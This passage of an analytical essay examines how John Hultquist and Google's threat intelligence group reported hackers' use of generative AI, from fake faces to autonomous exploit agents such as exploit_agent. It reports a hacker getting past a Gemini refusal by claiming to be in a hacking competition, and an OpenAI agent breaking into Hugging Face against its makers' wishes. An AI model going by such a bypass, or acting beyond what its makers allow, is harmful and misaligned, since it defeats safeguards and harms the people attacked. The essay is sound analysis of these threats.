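Hultquist also teaches. The Org lists him as an adjunct professor at Georgetown University since 2019 and at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies since 2022. Google Cloud mentions only Johns Hopkins, so he may have stopped teaching at Georgetown.

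### Evidence and inference in public

The October 2024 report on Ukraine is a good example of how GTIG separates what it observes from what it infers. The report has no named author, so it shows the standard of the group Hultquist works in, not necessarily his own writing.

The case involved a Telegram channel and website called Civil Defense, which offered Ukrainians free software for sharing the locations of military recruiters. The software came with malware that could steal passwords or take control of a phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw much of this directly. An established channel with more than 80,000 subscribers had promoted Civil Defense on 18 September. The website had a video showing people how to turn off Android's malware scanner. The software's map showed recruiters, but a single user had added all of them on the same day, so there was no sign that the map was really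 crowdsourced.

GTIG words its further claims more cautiously. It "assess[es]" that the hackers were probably paying for promotion, because the channels involved advertised that they took sponsors. It calls the operation "suspected" Russian. The malware was weak evidence of Russian involvement, since anyone could rent the Windows password stealer for $150 a month. The political material was better evidence. Civil Defense also spread content against conscription, apparently from pro-Russian social media, and the Russian embassy in South Africa posted one of its videos a day later. The embassy could have found that video somewhere else, so "suspected" seems about right.

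Hultquist is looser when he talks to reporters, as most people are, so readers have to do more to separate what has been observed from what he infers. In early 2024 The Washington Times carried his remark that much Russian disinformation activity had "moved off the major platforms" to places where it could operate more freely. Analysts can observe the move, at least if they also watch the smaller sites. The reason for it is an inference, though a natural one, because the large platforms had been deleting such accounts for years. The article's headline, that Russian messages about immigration were really meant to undercut aid to Ukraine, went further than his quoted remark.

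He was more careful about I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor whose internal documents leaked online in February 2024. He told reporters that it was "part of an ecosystem of contractors" with links to China's patriotic hackers, who attack foreign targets out of nationalism. He didn't claim in that statement that the government ordered any particular attack, or even that I-Soon itself had been a patriotic hacking group.

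The July 2025 interview with Watson is a more mixed case. Hultquist discussed young gangs such as Scattered Spider, which use stolen passwords and social engineering to break into companies and extort them. He said they would threaten people's families, and that even Russian criminals wouldn't do that. Investigators can observe such threats directly. He also put the gangs' earnings at tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, which is clearly a rough estimate given how wide the range is.

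He also said "There's no deterrent", because the gangs know they are unlikely to face serious consequences. This is a claim about what teenagers believe, and he supported it mainly by saying that he himself avoids crime partly because he doesn't want to go to jail. He also said that building a criminal case takes years, which better supports the weaker claim that punishment comes too late to deter many of them. The interview's statement that the average cybercriminal is often a teenager is Watson's own. The accompanying Mandiant figure, that 55% of attacks in 2024 were financially motivated, doesn't show the attackers' ages.

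Hultquist added that governments, particularly in Russia and Iran, let criminals keep operating in exchange for working for the state. If so, attribution gets harder, because identifying a hacker as a criminal no longer rules out government involvement. He had faced the same difficulty in 2016, when he couldn't say whether Sandworm was freelance.

He also recalled that early Chinese hacking emails had such bad spelling and grammar that he and his colleagues printed them out and pinned them to their cubicle walls. The emails are now very good, and he thinks this is because defenders improved and forced the hackers to keep up. That may be part of it, but the hackers have also had many more years of practice.

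## How Hultquist came to comment on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or computer code on request, became part of Hultquist's job because the hackers and propagandists his colleagues tracked had started using it. Mandiant had followed their use of it since at least 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. In 2023 he thought much of the alarm about it was speculation. By November 2026 he was warning that defenders would fall behind unless they used AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction.

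### Fake faces

The earliest use was for profile pictures. Generative adversarial networks, a kind of model, can produce a realistic photo of a person who doesn't exist. This helped people running fake accounts, because investigators can often trace a stolen photo to its real owner. *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (Cantos, Riddell and Revelli, 2023), a Mandiant report from 17 August 2023, listed ten countries whose supporters had used such faces in information operations, among them Russia, China, Iran and Cuba. One picture in a pro-Cuban network still had a text box naming the website it came from.

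In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, somebody circulated a fabricated video of President Zelensky as part of a false story that Ukraine had surrendered. The pro-Chinese campaign DRAGONBRIDGE used an AI-generated news presenter. It later used AI images that made American leaders look bad, but few people engaged with them.

Mandiant had much less to report about the use of AI in break-ins. North Korean spies seemed to have logged on to chatbots, but nobody knew why. Criminals had used altered voices and video in payment scams. Sellers on underground forums were also advertising AI services, though the ads were evidence of interest more than of attacks.

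Hultquist commented on generative AI that year in ITPro's *Mandiant says generative AI will empower new breed of information operations*, though he did not co-write the report. He said adoption was "still limited and primarily focused on social engineering". He had no doubt that criminals and governments would find AI useful, but called many estimates of how they would use it "speculative and not grounded in observation".

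He didn't name anyone, but the same article has a possible example. The security company Darktrace had seen "novel social engineering" rise by 135% in the first two months of 2023, and the article attributed this to attackers using AI to write scam emails. It didn't explain how anyone knew that AI had written the emails, and it noted elsewhere that few businesses had reliable tools for detecting this.

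The same difficulty affects Mandiant's own finding. An analyst can often recognise a fake face, but a well-written email could come from a chatbot or from somebody with good English. "Limited" was a fair description of the evidence, but hackers may have been using AI text more than Mandiant could see.

### What hackers asked Gemini

By January 2025, Mandiant's analysts were part of GTIG and had a better source, because the group could study what hackers asked Gemini.

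According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had sought Gemini's help with research, code and propaganda, but none had gained a novel technique from it. Google's analysts concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be", a line quoted in *America’s Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Lazzaro (2025) reached the same conclusion in Fortune's *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks*.

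The group's judgement matched what Hultquist had said in 2023. It rested on more direct evidence, but that evidence came from hackers who were willing to type their plans into a Google product. More careful hackers presumably avoided doing so.

*AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief later that year, shows the group's thinking starting to change. It is written as "we" on behalf of GTIG, and Hultquist's authorship is unconfirmed, so it is safest to treat it as the group's view. It argued that hackers had so far used AI mostly for things they could already do with enough money or effort, such as editing a picture or translating an email. But it expected hackers to begin using AI "imminently" in two new ways, to find unknown flaws in software and to automate break-ins.

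The piece reported "scant signs" that hackers were using AI to find software flaws or automate break-ins, and it argued mainly from what defenders could do. Google's AI agent Big Sleep had found more than 20 flaws, and if Google could build such an agent, so could a well-funded government. The clue about automated break-ins was that Chinese spies who got stuck partway into a network would ask Gemini what to do next, such as how to record passwords on a server that manages a company's virtual machines. An agent could ask such questions and act on the answers without the spy.

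The piece also predicted that Google would have trouble seeing any of this, because hackers would avoid mainstream public models for such work.

On 5 November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had found malware that queried an AI model while running, which it called "a new operational phase of AI abuse". The clearest case was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian military intelligence group APT28 used against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while it requested Windows commands from a Chinese open model to copy the victim's documents. It ran whatever commands it received and sent the files to the hackers. Security software often recognises malware by its fixed instructions, but the model generated some of PROMPTSTEAL's instructions only while the program was running.

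The report listed five pieces of malware with AI features. Hackers had used three in real operations, and the other two were experiments. One of the experiments, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid detection by antivirus programs, but its author had switched off the self-updating function and it couldn't yet break into anything. The claim of a "new phase" therefore rested on a few cases, though at least one involved a serious government group in a war.

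Other findings show how much Google could learn from hackers' use of Gemini. A Chinese hacker got a refusal from Gemini, then claimed to be in a hacking competition and got useful answers. An Iranian group pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and the encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

### From experiments to a zero-day

GTIG published the next of these reports, which it calls its AI Threat Tracker, on 12 February 2026. By 18 February, Hultquist's own emphasis had changed. Writing in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google newsletter for security executives, Hultquist (2026) put experiments with AI agents "among the most concerning developments". He gave the example of APT31, a Chinese group that was automating its research on targets. He added that North Korean and Iranian groups, which had used AI to polish their social engineering,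 were now using it to devise the approach and support complex exchanges with the target.

He presented the change as gradual, with hackers "slowly" working AI into their operations over several years. He seems to have been swayed by hackers starting to hand steps of the work to AI, which in 2023 they had mostly wanted for pictures and text. His summary went slightly further than the tracker. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that hackers were "beginning to show interest in building" such capabilities, while Hultquist wrote that they had begun to develop them. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) noted that there was no evidence yet of widespread use.

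The same article quoted Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, who called the tracker "a poorly orchestrated PR of Google's AI technology" at a time when investors were losing interest. He argued that AI could speed up simple tasks but wasn't good enough to write sophisticated malware or carry out a whole attack. He also thought Google might be liable for damage done by hackers it knew were using Gemini.

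Kolochenko had a point in February, and GTIG partly agreed with him, describing most of what it saw as AI assisting human hackers. But his doubts that AI could carry out a whole attack didn't hold up. In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that evidence doesn't depend on Google.

In May 2026 the first of the two predictions came true. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a zero-day that it believed criminals had found and exploited with AI's help. The flaw, in a popular tool for managing computers over the web, let an attacker who already had a working password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped them.

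The evidence that AI wrote the attack script is strong. The script had many tutorial-style comments, a textbook layout, and a made-up severity score that looked official. The evidence that AI also found the flaw is weaker. GTIG inferred this from the type of flaw, an exception written by the tool's developer that trusted something it shouldn't have. Standard testing programs look for crashes and tend to miss such mistakes. A language model can detect from the code that the exception contradicts the developer's purpose, but so can a good human reviewer. GTIG had "high confidence" that AI had supported both steps, and didn't think the model was Gemini.

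Hultquist was much less guarded than in 2023. "The era of AI-driven vulnerability and exploitation is already here," he told the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026, *'It's here': Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*). He thought criminals had more to gain from AI than spies, who usually work slowly and quietly. A gang stealing data for extortion is racing the defenders, and AI helps it move faster.

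Hultquist called the case "the tip of the iceberg" and "just the first tangible evidence that we can see" in IANS Research's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026). He told SiliconANGLE (2026) that for every such zero-day the group could trace to AI, there were "probably many more out there".

That estimate rests on one case, and in 2023 Hultquist might have asked what observation supported it. He did have some reasons. GTIG had watched a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. The criminals had also given themselves away by leaving the AI's comments in their script, which a more careful group would have deleted. But these reasons would apply equally well whether there were three other cases or three hundred.

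### The six-hour campaign

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next tracker on 8 September 2026. In the most striking case, described in ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up a team of AI agents there. The criminal took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details, using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and prepared instruction files. The agents scanned for weak systems, fixed their own errors and kept changing the internet addresses they attacked from. They collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

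Hultquist said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations had benefited. He expected criminals to favour "attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

The word "assume" matters in the first remark because no company can check every hacker. The assumption is sensible for defenders, who lose little by making it. The claim about benefits holds better in some areas than in others. Information operations, where Mandiant first noticed AI, are among the weaker cases. In May, GTIG had written that propagandists' use of Gemini hadn't given them any breakthrough capability.

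### "Stage 5"

The tracker of 16 November made the strongest claims. Google Threat Intelligence Group credits it to Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor, and Hultquist again supplied a comment. In an accompanying statement, Google said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

The main case was a system the researchers called exploit_agent, which they found on a server its operator had left exposed. Otto (2026) explained how it works in the CyberScoop article *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. When a software maker releases a fix, the system compares the code before and after to identify the flaw it repairs. The system then writes and launches an attack on that flaw, putting anyone who hasn't installed the fix at risk. It can use commercial AI models as well as models on the operator's own machines.

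The server also held data from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, which GTIG took as a sign that the hackers spoke Russian. It named no group or government, and language alone can rarely identify one.

The tracker also covered hackers' use of ready-made, publicly available attack frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), another case came in August, when attackers used language models to test known flaws in the print management program PaperCut, draw up lists of targets and go after hundreds of organisations.

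GTIG said the threat had reached "Stage 5", which Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, explained as the point at which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google's claim that exploit_agent worked with no human in the loop is consistent with this if the human only sets the system up. The configuration file told the user where to enter the access keys for AI services, so somebody had to start the system, but it didn't need approval for each attack. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described it more carefully than Google did, as a system set up to get from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each step".

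It is harder to judge how well the system worked. Vanderlee told Information Age that this was the first case GTIG had identified in which hackers automated everything from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorised access. But Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, Matthews (2026) noted in Newsweek's *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. The stolen data shows that at least one break-in succeeded. The same server also held more ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites, so outsiders can't tell how many of the break-ins ran unattended from start to finish.

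Hultquist's comment was less alarming than the slogan. He said that, for the most part, attackers weren't using groundbreaking methods and were going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

The cases mostly support his view. Exploit_agent depends on fixes that are already public, and the PaperCut attackers used known flaws. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) also found attackers' AI agents using standard tools in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a Palo Alto Networks study. The tools also have many faults. They leave obvious traces. When the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work.

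In the tracker, however, GTIG counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. Otto's article doesn't attribute the rise to AI, and "for the most part" allows for one. But if the rise continues, Hultquist's qualification will become less reassuring, because no patch is available when hackers first exploit a zero-day.

"Autonomous" has a narrow meaning here. Hultquist was talking about people who want to break into something and leave the steps to AI. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI hadn't wanted its agent to break in. Mancini's article goes straight from Hultquist's comments to that incident and to calls for regulation, so a reader could easily think Hultquist was warning about AI systems that act against their makers. His comments on the trackers don't address that question, so they don't show his view on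 it.

### A warning from a company that sells the remedy

Hultquist concluded in November that "we will have to embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. Google also sells agentic defense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), an announcement Google published on the same day, presented the findings together with a product called Google AI Threat Defense. Hultquist's February newsletter had also mentioned Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google agent that repairs flaws.

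Kolochenko's suspicion of marketing is therefore reasonable, although he runs a security company himself. Google chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't inspect most of the evidence. It also sees misuse of Gemini far better than misuse of other models. Exploit_agent became known because its operator left a server open, and one Chinese group in the September tracker ran its own model on cloud computers it had broken into. Google can show that such attacks happen, but it can't reliably estimate how common they are.

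However, GTIG and Mandiant also had something to sell in 2023 and January 2025, when they published reports that played down the threat. A company that only wanted to frighten customers would probably not have called AI "not yet the game-changer" when so many others were saying the opposite.

The Palo Alto Networks study, which came eight days after the November tracker, offered some support from outside Google. Dekel and Fakterman had themselves tracked campaigns in which attackers used AI agents to automate break-ins, so Google isn't the only source for the trend. But Palo Alto Networks also sells defences, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a disinterested source's would be. Costello works at a university, but his comments were about Google's findings and aren't separate evidence.

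Even if Hultquist is right about the attacks, his remedy doesn't automatically follow. If most attackers use known flaws, installing fixes promptly would stop many of them. But as Costello told Information Age, a fix is public as soon as it is released and protects only those who have installed it. If a system like exploit_agent can turn a fix into an attack within hours, many organisations won't keep up by hand. That is a good argument for automating updates, but it doesn't show that organisations need AI agents to do it or should buy them from Google.
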